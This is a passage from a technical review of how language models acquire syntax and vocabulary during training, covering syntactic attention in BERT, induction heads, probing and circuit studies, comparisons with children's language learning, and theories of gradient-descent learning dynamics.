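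The penalty may affect more than syntax, though. Grammatically related words are often close together, and the penalised models attended much less to nearby words in general, so some of the damage could come from losing local context. A useful control would penalise attention between words that are equally close but not grammatically related.

A permanent penalty also can't show whether the network needs syntactic attention whenever it processes a sentence or needs to have gone through the stage at the right time. Removing the penalty partway through training is a better test of the second possibility.

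### Removing the penalty early or late

The penalised models' loss had its own early, sudden drop at around step 6,000, and for a while they predicted words better than the normal models. Chen and colleagues think these models had found a different strategy that relies on the wider context instead of local structure.

The evidence comes from a test of how well the models predicted a hidden word in text fragments of different lengths. The penalised models improved first on the longest fragments and then on progressively shorter ones. This is roughly the reverse of the usual n-gram phases, in which models match short word sequences before longer ones. The two results are not fully comparable, because very short fragments are unlike anything in BERT's training, and a model may do badly on them for that reason alone.

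When the penalty ended well before step 6,000, syntactic attention appeared sooner and more strongly than in normal training. Removing the penalty after 3,000 steps gave the best loss at step 100,000, but the benefit was small. The loss was 1.75 instead of 1.77, there was no significant gain on BLiMP, and the advantage was gone by step 300,000. Chen and colleagues had picked this model because it had the lowest loss among several removal times, so part of the difference may be luck.

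When suppression lasted long enough for models to adopt the alternative strategy, they never showed the sudden rise in syntactic attention, even after the penalty ended. The worst time to remove the penalty was during the change at around step 6,000, when doing so lowered performance on every measure. Removing it later did less damage.

A network can therefore keep improving at word prediction without the sudden jump in syntactic attention, although in these experiments its grammar was usually worse. All the models that trained normally did show the jump, so the order of learning could still be very consistent in ordinary training.

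### Do left-to-right models show the same drop?

Unlike BERT, most current models predict from left to right. In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) looked for the same sequence in Pythia and in small GPT-2 models. They mainly asked why models' surprisal becomes worse at predicting human reading times after a certain point in training, but they also tracked UAS and BLiMP.

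In Pythia, UAS jumped at about 512 million tokens, and BLiMP accuracy rose sharply right after. The jump came around step 250, while Pythia's learning rate was still warming up, so the training schedule is harder to rule out as a cause than it was for BERT.

In the GPT-2 models, BLiMP accuracy began to rise at about 4 million tokens. It leveled off between 32 and 64 million tokens, when UAS jumped, and then rose again. Some of the improvement therefore came before syntactic attention developed. This fits the finding that word frequency and short word sequences are enough to solve some BLiMP contrasts.

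Aoyama and Wilcox also repeated the suppression experiment with a two-layer GPT-2. From about the point where UAS normally jumps, the model without a penalty scored highest on BLiMP and the model with the strongest penalty scored lowest. So the link between syntactic attention and grammar holds in at least one small left-to-right model. It is less clear whether the loss also drops suddenly, as it does in BERT, because their paper has no loss curves for these models. Average surprisal fell smoothly in Chang and colleagues' GPT-2 runs.

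Aoyama and Wilcox found that the number of training tokens at which these transitions occur also depends on the batch size, the amount of text processed per step.

### Induction heads

The best-known sudden change in left-to-right models involves induction heads, which copy patterns from earlier in the text. If a text contains "Mrs Dalloway" and later "Mrs" again, an induction head attends to "Dalloway" and makes the model more likely to predict it next. To detect these heads, Aoyama and Wilcox gave the models a random sequence of 50 tokens twice in a row. They measured how strongly each head attended, during the repeat, to the token that had followed the current one the first time.

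In Pythia, induction heads emerged after the jump in syntactic attention, between one and two billion tokens into training. In the two-layer GPT-2, both changes happened at about the same time. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) cites earlier work that found induction heads emerging after models have learned bigrams, which is consistent with the n-gram phases.

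Induction heads copy from earlier text, however, which helps little in choosing between "themselves" and "herself" in a short sentence without repetition. Aoyama and Wilcox also trained models with a penalty on copying. These models used earlier text less, but Aoyama and Wilcox did not report their BLiMP scores.

### Circuits over the course of training

A circuit is a small part of a network that is enough to perform one task. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) searched for circuits in checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. One of its four tasks was subject-verb agreement, in which the model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The keys on the cabinet".

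To find the circuit, they compared this input with a "corrupted" one, "The key on the cabinet". They looked for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when all the other connections carried signals from the corrupted input. The method therefore takes a checkpoint and pairs of inputs, and produces a list of the heads and feed-forward layers that matter for the task. (Feed-forward layers process each word position separately, between the attention steps.)

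Models of different sizes learned each task after similar amounts of text, and above a certain size, extra parameters did not speed up learning. The attention heads needed for two of the other tasks also appeared at similar points in models of different sizes, at or just before the point where performance improved. This may partly explain why models of different sizes learn in the same order, although all the Pythia models were also trained in very similar ways.

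The attention heads that perform a task can change during training even when performance doesn't. Tigges and colleagues studied how Pythia models complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying names after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion, and other heads took over. The overall method for this task stayed the same throughout. Tigges and colleagues did not run the same check for agreement.

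Their agreement circuits also consisted mainly of feed-forward layers, with little involvement from attention heads. This is consistent with the BERT experiment, because attention still has to carry information about "keys" to the verb's position. But it means UAS covers only part of what changes inside a network as it learns agreement.

### Probes at successive checkpoints

UAS and circuit analysis each focus on a specific mechanism or task. Probes, the small classifiers that van der Wal and colleagues used on Pythia, are broader. Training a new probe at each checkpoint shows when a given kind of information becomes easy to extract, but not whether the network uses it.

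In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, and tested about 62 checkpoints. They used both probes and tests that need no classifier, including BLiMP, and recorded when each average score first reached 97% of its best value. Scores on the probes for linguistic information reached that level 20% of the way through training, and BLiMP scores reached it at 36%. Most tests of facts and common sense took more than half of the training run.

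This order held for training on encyclopedia articles, news or stories, and for 4, 12 or 36 gigabytes of text. The result supports the finding that grammar generally comes before other skills, and extends it to a masked model. However, the threshold is relative, which causes the usual problems. For example, the model did best on one reasoning test before any training, so it would count as having learned that skill at step 0.

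Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023), in *Subspace Chronicles*, looked more closely at the early steps. They used public BERT checkpoints from five seeds and trained 29 additional early ones for each seed, because many scores were already close to their final level at step 20,000. Besides accuracy, they measured codelength:

codelength = bits needed for the labels, given the probe + bits needed to describe the probe

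A complicated probe can score well even if the information is poorly organised, but describing the probe takes more bits. A short codelength therefore means that the network represents the information simply and consistently.

Accuracy on most of the nine tasks rose steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000. Part-of-speech accuracy reached 90% of its final value in that period. Accuracy on grammatical dependencies also improved most then, but kept rising until about step 100,000. Van der Wal and colleagues found that probe accuracy in Pythia rose over the same range of steps, although each Pythia step covers far more text.

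Chen and colleagues found that UAS had already levelled off by step 20,000 in the public BERT runs, which these probes partly use. The probes therefore don't show that information about syntax is present in BERT before syntactic attention appears. To find out which comes first, researchers would need to measure both on the same early checkpoints.

Each probe also picks out a set of directions in the network's internal space, which shows where the network stores the information. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found that the directions for linguistically related tasks were more similar during the period of fast learning than before or after it. For different seeds at the same training step, the directions were more than 80° apart, where 90° would mean no overlap. Networks can store the same information in different directions, so this doesn't show that the models had learned different things.

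### Matching features across checkpoints

A probe finds only information that researchers already have labels for. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) instead uses an algorithm, called a crosscoder, to find the categories. The crosscoder takes a network's internal activity on the same text at two or three checkpoints. It learns one list of 16,384 features that can reconstruct the activity at every checkpoint, with only a few features active at a time. Because the checkpoints share this list, researchers can follow a single feature through training.

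To see which features matter for grammar, they estimated how much a model's preference for the correct verb form would change if a feature were set to zero. They then calculated each checkpoint's share of the total effect:

share(c) = |effect at checkpoint c| / sum of |effects| at all checkpoints

In a Pythia model with one billion parameters, agreement accuracy rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens. The model seemed to learn simpler cases, such as agreement with irregular plurals, by one billion tokens, and cases with a distracting clause by four billion. Some of the features that mattered for agreement were:

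| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| the word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| the singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Bayazit and colleagues conclude that models start with features for particular word pieces and gradually build more abstract ones. A feature for plural nouns that refer to people is more useful for agreement than one for "-ans", which also occurs in singular words. This order would also fit the models' early reliance on word frequency and short sequences. But the "woman" feature mattered early, faded and then mattered again, so general features do not simply replace specific ones.

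The shares measure how an effect divides between checkpoints, not how large it is. Three checkpoints are also too few to tell whether a feature appeared suddenly. But the method reveals changes that don't show up in accuracy. In a one-billion-parameter OLMo model, agreement accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, while the network's internal activity kept changing until training ended at 3 trillion.

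### Breakthroughs hidden in a smooth loss curve

A smooth loss curve can hide many sudden changes. If a network learns a hundred small skills abruptly, each at a different step, the average loss will fall almost evenly. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, tried to find these changes without choosing the skills in advance.

Their method, POLCA, takes closely spaced checkpoints from one run and splits the loss in two ways. It follows each word in the test text separately, and it divides each change in the weights into movements along a set of fixed directions. For a word x and a direction b, the change in loss between two checkpoints is approximately

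change ≈ (slope of x's loss along b) × (distance the weights moved along b)

If the slope of a word's loss along a direction is −2 and the weights moved by 0.1 in that direction, the movement lowered the word's loss by about 0.2. The full method adds a correction for curvature. An algorithm then groups words whose loss changed at similar times along the same direction. Researchers still have to interpret these groups.

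POLCA was first tested on a small network that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the digits by their ordinary loss curves did not isolate the skill of carrying a one, because at most 51% of the digits in any group involved a carry. With POLCA, the best group reached 97%.

They then trained a three-layer model with 40 million parameters on Wikipedia. One group contained places where the model had to predict "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause. Another contained appositives, noun phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "Paris, the capital of France". The loss on appositives moved in the opposite direction to the loss on similar-looking phrases that were not appositives, such as items in a list. The loss on these groups changed suddenly along particular directions while their ordinary loss changed smoothly.

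This is weak evidence that grammar learning consists of many small breakthroughs. The method dates each change with the same break-point formula, which finds a break in every curve. The grammatical labels are also loose. A group got an automatic label if one or two parts of speech covered 70% of its words at a given position, and the researchers then refined the label by reading ten examples. Kangaslahti and colleagues did not test whether the changes coincided with improvements on minimal pairs, or whether they came in the same order in another run. The method needs frequent checkpoints and a lot of computation, which has so far limited it to very small models.

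## Comparison with the order in which children learn language

Children learn very differently from neural networks. They hear speech instead of reading text, can often see what people are talking about, and need much less language. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, estimates that a child hears at most 30 to 40 million words by age three, while developers routinely train models on trillions. If children and models still learned grammar in the same order, the most likely cause would be the language itself, since it is the main thing they share. A difference in order would more likely come from the learner or the input.

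The evidence that language models and children learn syntax in the same order comes from only three constructions. There is far more data on how children learn words, and models clearly learn words in a different order.

### The order in children

*A First Language* (Brown, 1973) studied the order in which children learn 14 English grammatical morphemes, which are small words and endings such as "in", the plural "-s" and the past-tense "-ed". The order was almost identical across children, and the complexity of each morpheme's meaning and grammar predicted its place. Brown counted a morpheme as acquired once a child used it in at least 90% of the places that require it. Children usually reach that level on all 14 by about age four, according to *Multiphase Structured Latent Curve Models for Count Response Data*.

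A list from the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association gives Brown's order for children. "In" and "on" come early, followed by the plural "-s" and irregular past forms like "ate". "A" and "the" come later, and the "-s" in "Susie drinks" later still. The last form in the list is the shortened "is" in "Mommy's crying".

Brown's order came from only three children, and it may be less fixed than it seemed. In a later comparison, the order in three other children correlated only weakly with it.

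The main evidence on the order in which children learn whole sentence structures comes from Hebrew. In *Stages rather than ages in the acquisition of movement structures*, Friedmann and Reznick (2021) asked children to repeat sentences and recorded their everyday speech. The children first used simple sentences, then questions with words like "what" and "where", and then relative clauses, as in "the boy that I saw".

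Most of these children were recorded only once, so the order comes from comparing children with each other. If nearly every child who uses relative clauses also uses questions, but many who use questions don't use relative clauses, questions probably come first. Only one of 56 speech samples broke this pattern. The age at which children reached each stage varied much more than the order did. One child had reached the question stage at 18 months, and another had not reached it at 26 months.

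### Three constructions in GPT-2

Evanson and colleagues compared these stages with their 48 GPT-2 models, which had trained on Wikipedia articles. Since the models learned 64 skills in a similar order (an average correlation of 0.74), it makes sense to ask whether their typical order matches that of children. Only three of the tests in the study corresponded well to something in the Hebrew data, which covered 54 children aged 18 months to almost six years:

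| Stage | What the children used | What the models had to get right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | simple sentences ("The boy sang") | verb agreement in simple sentences |
| 2 | questions ("What sound does a cow make?") | verb agreement in questions |
| 3 | relative clauses ("The boy that I saw sang") | verb agreement across a relative clause |

In 46 of the 48 runs, the models learned the three kinds of agreement in the same order as children. Three skills can be learned in six orders, so Evanson and colleagues put the probability of this by chance at (1/6)⁴⁶, or about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁶.

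That number greatly overstates the evidence because it was calculated as if the 48 runs were independent. They all had the same architecture, training text and test sentences, so they would probably have agreed with each other whatever the order was. If models share a single order, the probability that it matches the children's by chance is one in six.

The match may also depend on the criterion for counting a skill as learned. In the comparison with children, the criterion was accuracy above 55%. Under the study's main criterion, reaching 90% of final accuracy, agreement in simple sentences was one of the last skills the models learned.

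The children and the models were also assessed on different skills. A construction counted as learned if it occurred in a Hebrew-speaking child's speech sample of about 150 utterances, whereas the models had to choose the right verb form inside that construction in English. English-speaking children produce simple sentences well before they reliably add the "-s" in "Susie drinks", one of the later morphemes on Brown's list. The first-stage test for the models is therefore closer to something that English-speaking children learn fairly late.

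At the third stage, the models matched the verb to the nearest noun instead of learning the grammar.

Evanson and colleagues conclude that the models learned real syntax for the first two stages, but the evidence for the second is thin. They tested it with sentences like "The cat of the lady is hungry", and when the two nouns differed in number, the models barely reached chance. GPT-2 Large, which had trained on over 200 times as much text, scored above 75% on the difficult sentences of both stages. Larger models can evidently learn these rules, but GPT-2 Large was tested only after training, so its scores don't show the order in which it learned them.

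### In parallel or one after another

Two learners can master skills in the same order but in different ways. In sequential learning, a harder skill starts to improve only after the learner has mastered the easier ones. In parallel learning, all skills improve from the start but at different speeds. Both can produce the same acquisition times, so researchers need the full learning curves to tell them apart.

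Evanson and colleagues divided the 64 skills into early, middle and late groups. Scores in all three groups began to rise almost immediately, but at clearly different speeds. The three kinds of agreement in the comparison with children also improved in parallel.

This is good evidence that test scores rise in parallel, but weaker evidence that grammatical knowledge does. The models never learned the rule for agreement across relative clauses, yet their scores on it rose from the start, apparently because they used the shortcut of matching the nearest noun. The models could still learn rules one after another, with each rule replacing a shortcut that had already raised the score.

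The Hebrew recordings can't show which kind of learning children do, because they record whether a child used a construction but not how well the child understood it before using it.

### The same stages in Italian

*Acquisition in Babies and Machines* (Rossi, Formichi and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of constructions, with 8,900 Italian sentences of 17 types. The order in which children acquire grammar is still in dispute, and the paper also compared two theories about it. One, Growing Trees, is based on the Hebrew stages. Linguists draw the structure of a sentence as a tree, and in this theory children acquire the lower parts of the tree first. Questions with "what" need a middle part and relative clauses need a higher one. In the rival theory, Neo-Emergentism, children start with broad categories and gradually divide them into finer ones, and basic questions appear in the first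 stage.

On average, four Italian models assigned lower probabilities to sentences from later stages. Grouping the sentences into the three Growing Trees stages helped explain these probabilities, even after adjusting for sentence length, but grouping them into the rival theory's two stages did not.

There were also clear mismatches. Growing Trees places "why" questions in the last stage, but they were very predictable for all four models. Simple sentences with an object, which children use early, were harder to predict than expected.

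The method is also a weak test of grammar. A sentence can be improbable because of its words or topic, and without an ungrammatical version to compare it with, it is hard to tell whether a model has learned the construction. Only one of the four models, a small GPT-2 trained on three million tokens of speech to children, was tracked during training. It separated all three stages, and the gap between the second and third shrank as training continued. Most of the evidence therefore shows which sentences are hard for models after training, not which ones they learned first.

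### Which words come first

Data on children's vocabulary are much richer. Wordbank, a public database, collects checklists on which parents mark the words their child says. A word's age of acquisition is the age at which half of the children say it. Chang and Bergen compared these ages with the training steps at which their four networks learned the same words, using surprisal to judge when a word had been learned.

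Children and the networks learn almost entirely different words first. Children's first words include "mommy", "ball", "woof" and "yum", while the networks began with words like "the", "of" and "was" and learned "yum" among the last. Children learn "if" late, although it is more common than 90% of the words in speech to children.

Chang and Bergen then used regression to test which properties of a word predict when it is learned:

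| Property | Children | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| More frequent | earlier, but a weak predictor alone | much earlier |
| More concrete | earlier | no significant effect |
| More letters | later | earlier |
| Occurs in longer sentences | later | later, except in the left-to-right LSTM |
| Part of speech | nouns first, function words last | verbs and adjectives before nouns and function words in left-to-right models; no significant effect in the others |

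Together, the five properties explained 92% to 95% of the variance in the networks and 43% in children.

The effect of word length is odd because the networks receive each of these words as a single token, with no information about its spelling. Chang and Bergen suggest that short words tend to have more meanings, which makes them harder to predict. For children, short words are easier to say, and this may matter more than how many meanings they have.

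We wouldn't expect a learner that has only text to favour concrete words, since it can't see the things they name. Chang and Bergen conclude that children probably learn nouns and concrete words early because of their experience of the world and of other people, not because of patterns in the language. Sentence length is the one property that affects children and models in much the same way. Text statistics alone could therefore explain why children are slower to learn words that occur in long sentences.

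Part of the contrast comes from the training text. The networks were trained on books and on Wikipedia, where words like "yum" are rare. Sentences in this text averaged 15 tokens, compared with 4.5 in the transcripts of speech to children.

### Other ways to measure word learning

The contrast could also come from the measure. Chang and Bergen tested each word only in places where it occurs, so a model could score well on "zebra" by giving it a high probability everywhere, even where it doesn't belong.

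Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt (2025), in *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models*, compared nine measures. They used three sets of contexts: those where the word occurs, those where it doesn't, and both together. For each set, they calculated the word's average surprisal in real text, its average surprisal in contexts weighted by the model's own predictions, and the model's distance from a much larger model, Llama-3.1 8B. That distance is the average over contexts c of

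|log q(w | c) − log r(w | c)|

where q is the probability that the small model gives to word w and r is the large model's. It is zero if the two models agree everywhere.

Researchers trained GPT-2 models with three seeds on each of three collections of text: 29 million tokens of speech to children, a 100-million-word mix that includes such speech, and about 600 million words of books, Wikipedia and subtitles. Many of the measures of word learning were only weakly or negatively correlated with one another, so they ranked the same words in quite different orders.

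How much frequency mattered also depended on how learning was measured. In the models trained on the most text, frequency alone explained 61% of the variance in learning times when learning was measured with Chang and Bergen's kind of surprisal, but only 6% when it was measured in contexts where the word doesn't occur. The finding that models learn words in order of frequency therefore partly reflects the choice of measure.

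None of the measures produced an order like the children's. No correlation was stronger than 0.31 in either direction, and training the models on speech to children did not bring their order closer to the children's.

Some of these low correlations may be due to noise. Several curves did not rise or fall steadily, so Ficarra and colleagues counted a word as learned when its curve stopped changing much. On one measure, the words they examined closely all settled late and at about the same time. An order based on such small differences would be unlikely to correlate with anything. But the measures with clear, steady curves did not match the order in which children learn words either.

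More recently, *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) tested whether the order in which models learn words improves a prediction of children's ages of acquisition based on frequency, concreteness and word class. To count as an improvement, adding this order had to lower the AIC, a score that penalises extra predictors, by more than 2, but it raised the AIC by 0.66.

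The same study trained models on the language that individual children heard, and tested how well these models predicted which words each of 20 children could say. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* reports a small but statistically significant advantage for the models. However, word frequency alone did slightly better, and the models' advantage disappeared after controlling for frequency.

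### Children speed up

Children and models also differ in how much they gain from each new piece of language. Frank analysed repeated vocabulary checklists from 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. Leaving out constants, his model is

log odds that a child says a word = child's efficiency + κ × log(age) − difficulty of the word

If κ is 1, every hour of listening counts equally and the odds rise in proportion to age, so they would increase by a factor of 1.2 between 20 and 24 months. Frank's estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3, depending on the group of children. With a κ of 10.6, the odds increase about sevenfold over the same four months.

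A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" the day after hearing it a few times. Frank suggests that older children process speech faster and use the words and grammar they already know to work out new ones.

He then trained GPT-2 models on 24 million words of speech to children and fitted a similar curve to each word's surprisal. The values of κ clustered around 1, which indicates no acceleration. He also found no acceleration when he trained separate models on increasing amounts of text, from half a million words to 24 million.

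The checklists record what children say, so some of the acceleration could come from learning to speak rather than learning words. Two learners can also speed up differently and still learn in the same order. But these models trained on transcripts of what children hear, so the difference in acceleration makes it harder to attribute the differences between children and models to their input alone.

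### What small models can show about children

Much of this research is part of a debate about whether children are born with knowledge of grammar. According to the "poverty of the stimulus" argument, the sentences children hear fit many possible grammars, so children need inborn constraints to arrive at the right one. Some researchers think language models refute this, since they learn grammar without such constraints.

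In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) reviewed the best models from nine studies, including three rounds of the BabyLM Challenge, and concluded that these models have not shown that a learner can do without inborn constraints. The highest BLiMP score was 81% for a model trained on 10 million words and 86% for one trained on 100 million, compared with a human level they take to be about 90%. Models did much worse on the rarer constructions at the centre of the debate, with a GPT-2 trained on 10 million words scoring 65% on a benchmark of these. They add that such results do not prove that inborn constraints are necessary.

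It is also questionable how closely the models' training resembles a child's experience. Researchers disagree about what a realistic collection of text would contain, and the share of transcribed speech in the studies' training text ranges from 0% to 100%. Most of the models were trained on the same text three to ten times, whereas a child hears each sentence once.

Bazin and colleagues found that replacing written text with speech to children had no consistent effect on grammar scores. They argue that a good model of a child should be sensitive to this change, and conclude that children and language models learn by different computations.

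The conclusion is plausible, given the results on words, but this argument for it is weak. Equal scores could mean only that both kinds of text contain enough evidence for the contrasts in the test. Bazin and colleagues mention that children in some communities hear very little speech addressed to them, so it is unclear how much the change should matter even for a child. Their comparison also uses only final scores, so it can't show whether models trained on speech to children learn grammar in a more child-like order.

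## Explanations from the way networks are trained

Nearly all the models in these studies are trained by gradient descent or a close variant of it. If networks trained this way learn some patterns faster than others, models with different architectures and training texts could learn grammar in the same order. The clearest support for this view comes from a network simple enough that its whole course of learning can be calculated.

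### A network with an exact solution

In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) studied deep linear networks, which only multiply the input by one set of weights and then multiply the result by another. Such a network can't represent anything that a single set of weights couldn't, so it would be a poor model of language, but it learns in distinct stages.

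The training data contain patterns, each linking a combination of inputs to a combination of outputs. If the inputs are names of living things and the outputs are their properties, one pattern might link the birds to wings and feathers. Each pattern has a strength s, which is higher the more often and more reliably its inputs and outputs go together. (Formally, s is a singular value of the input-output correlation matrix.)

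If a is how strongly the network represents a pattern so far, then under gradient descent

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where τ is a time constant set by the learning rate. The factor (s − a) is the remaining error. The factor a appears because the two layers multiply each other, so neither can learn much while the other is close to zero. Learning is therefore slow at first, then speeds up, and levels off as a approaches s. This S-shaped curve reaches half strength at

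t = (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1)

where a₀ is the starting value of a. With τ = 1 and a₀ = 0.01, a pattern of strength 4 reaches half strength at about 0.75 and a pattern of strength 1 at about 2.3. When the strong pattern is half learned, the weak one has reached only 4% of its final strength.

Learning the strongest patterns first depends on the network as well as on the patterns' strengths in the data. A network with a single layer of weights, trained on the same data, follows τ da/dt = s − a. If it starts from zero, every pattern reaches half its final strength at the same time, 0.69τ. The two-layer network can represent the same functions, so the difference in timing must come from its extra layer.

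The formula assumes small starting weights, layers that are already aligned with the patterns, and inputs that are uncorrelated and vary equally. Simulations that started from small random weights came close to it. A network with a nonlinear step also came close, although Saxe and colleagues say that this result probably depends on the task. Words in real text are correlated and differ in how common they are, so the formula can't be applied directly to a language model.

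### Image classifiers that learn in the same order

Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, looked for a shared learning order in much larger networks. They trained groups of image classifiers with different starting weights and batches. After each pass through the training data, they recorded the fraction of networks that classified each image correctly.

On most images, either nearly all the networks were right or nearly all were wrong. If they had learned independently and each was right half the time, about half of them would be right on any given image.

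Averaging an image's share over all of training gives a score for how early the networks learn it. These scores correlated at 0.99 between two groups of ResNet-50 networks, at 0.97 between ResNet-50 and another architecture, DenseNet, and at 0.87 between ResNet-50 and the older AlexNet. AlexNet makes almost twice as many errors as ResNet-50. ResNet-50 first learned the images that AlexNet could learn, then learned others. Choshen and colleagues later looked for the same pattern in grammar.

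But gradient descent doesn't always produce a shared order. It disappeared when Hacohen and colleagues gave the images random labels, and on some artificial datasets. The images alone don't determine the order either. AdaBoost, a non-neural method that combines many simple classifiers, learned ordinary images in an order that had a correlation of only 0.35 with the networks' order.

Hacohen and colleagues did not explain why some images are easier than others. One possible explanation is that gradient descent in a linear network learns fastest along the top principal components, the directions in which the inputs vary most. Their experiments make this kind of explanation plausible, because purely linear versions of their networks also learned much the same images first, and the ordinary networks started with roughly those images.

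The equivalent for language is easy to calculate for a toy linear model with one layer of weights, trained on squared error to predict the next word from the current one. The weights for a word change only when that word occurs, so if it makes up a share p of the text, they get halfway to their final values after a time of 0.69τ/p. If one word is ten times as common as another, the model learns what follows it ten times as fast. This fits the strong effect of word frequency on when language models learn words, but it doesn't explain when they learn a contrast such as "themselves" against "herself" after a distant noun.

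### Statistics of increasing complexity

A pattern's simplicity can also be defined by how many variables one has to consider together. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) found that image classifiers initially rely on averages and on how pairs of values vary together, and only later use relationships among three or more values. This tendency is called distributional simplicity bias.

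To test whether networks learn simple statistics first, Belrose and colleagues edited images from one class to have the averages and pairwise statistics of another, without redrawing the objects in them. Early in training, networks often assigned the edited images to the new class. In one architecture this happened over 40% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing, and the effect faded as training continued.

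They also proved that n-gram frequencies are the same kind of statistic. Suppose we represent a text as a table of zeros and ones, with a 1 wherever a given word fills a given position. The average of one entry is then the frequency of a word, and the average product of two entries is how often two words occur together. Pythia's early move from unigrams to bigrams is therefore an example of the same bias.

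Their explanation for the bias is informal. The average loss can be written as a sum of terms, one for each order of statistics, and the term for order n is divided by n! (6 for the third order, 24 for the fourth). In an untrained network the higher-order terms should be small, so gradient descent can initially reduce the loss more through the lower-order terms.

Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, extended the test beyond neighbouring words. They built artificial "clones" of Wikipedia text that preserve relationships among only a limited number of words. To make them, they trained a modified transformer whose number of layers sets the limit:

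largest group of words = 2^(layers − 1) + 1

One layer captures relationships between two words, two layers capture those among three, and three layers capture those among five. An ordinary BERT-like model, trained on the real text and tested on the clones, had similar loss on all of them for about 20 passes through the text. Its loss stopped improving after about 60 passes on the clones that kept only relationships within small groups of words, but continued to improve on those with larger groups. Large language models usually process most of their text only once, so the timing may not carry over to them.

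Rende and colleagues suggest a mechanism much like the one in the deep linear network. In a simplified two-layer version of their model, the last layer can learn pairs by itself, but the earlier layer affects the output only through the last one. If all the weights start at zero, only the last layer can begin to learn.

The number of words in a relationship doesn't depend on how far apart they are. In "The keys on the old cabinet are", "keys" and "are" form a pair despite the four words between them. But to work out that "keys" and not "cabinet" determines the verb, a model must consider at least one more word, such as "on". This theory therefore predicts that models first associate verbs with nouns and only later identify the subject. Evanson and colleagues' models did get stuck on a shortcut of this kind, matching the verb to the nearest noun. Because the theory ignores distance, it doesn't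 explain why they used the nearest one.

### From one plateau to the next

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) proposes a mechanism that could apply to many architectures. In this paper, a function is simple if the network can express it with few units. A unit is a neuron in an ordinary layer, a kernel (a small filter) in an image network, or an attention head in a transformer.

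A saddle is a point where the slope of the loss is zero but the loss still falls in some direction, like a mountain pass. Gradient descent slows down near a saddle, which produces a plateau in the loss. Zhang and colleagues prove that a small network's best solution is also a flat point for a larger network of the same design. This point is usually a saddle, because the larger network can use its extra units to lower the loss. Training can then move from one saddle to the next, bringing one or a few more units into use each time.

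Small starting weights favour this path, but for different reasons in different networks. In a linear network, all the units grow along the strongest pattern first, as in Saxe and colleagues' solution. In a simplified form of attention, one head outgrows the others. The basic effect is visible in the equation

dv/dt = v²

where v is the size of a head's weights. If one head starts at 0.01 and another at 0.008, the second is still below 0.04 when the first reaches 1.

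Several of the theory's predictions held in simulations. Making all the patterns equally strong removed the later plateaus in linear networks but only shortened them in the attention model, whose heads still start at different sizes. Adding heads also shortened the attention model's plateaus, but adding neurons to a linear network had little effect.

In the attention model, the random starting weights determine which head grows first. Two runs could therefore use different heads at the same stage of learning, which may be one reason models can behave alike despite internal differences.

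It is uncertain how far this applies to language models. Zhang and colleagues analyse the dynamics of only two-layer networks, though they show similar plateaus in some deeper ones. Large random starting weights generally prevent the sequence, and some common nonlinear functions probably do too. Language models' average loss doesn't normally plateau for long, though a smooth average can hide many small steps.

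### Skills in order of usefulness

The quanta hypothesis is about skills instead of units. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suggest that what a network learns consists of separate skills, or "quanta", which it either has or lacks. A well-trained network should learn them in order of how much they reduce the loss. In the basic model every skill helps equally each time it is needed, so the order depends only on how often that is:

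frequency of skill k ∝ k^−(α+1)

steps needed to learn it ∝ 1 / frequency

With α = 0.4, the tenth most common skill occurs about one twenty-fifth as often as the most common one and takes about 25 times as long to learn.

To test this, they trained a small network on 500 puzzles. For each puzzle, the network had to work out whether a particular set of three bits contained an odd number of ones. Some puzzles appeared much more often than others. The loss on each puzzle dropped suddenly, generally earlier for the more common puzzles, but the average loss fell smoothly.

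The evidence from language is more limited. One study grouped 10,000 of a small Pythia model's correct predictions by which weights each one depended on. Many of the groups corresponded to a recognisable skill, such as continuing a numbered list. Group sizes fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, close to the predicted −1.08. The study used a fully trained model, so it doesn't show when the model learned each skill.

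Michaud and colleagues think their riskiest assumption is that each skill is learned either completely or not at all. If this is right, most predictions must depend on several skills, because the loss on most words improved at several model sizes. Michaud and colleagues also treat the skills as independent, although some may require others.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares the quanta model with a "domino" model, in which one skill starts to improve once another is complete. The domino model fits published data on how loss falls with model size and training time somewhat better, but the paper does not claim that the model fully describes the data. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) mentions the possibility that training on broad data supplies the prerequisites for a narrow skill.

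The parallel improvement in grammar that Evanson and colleagues found fits the quanta model better than the domino model, although shortcuts may explain part of it.

### What the theories predict about grammar

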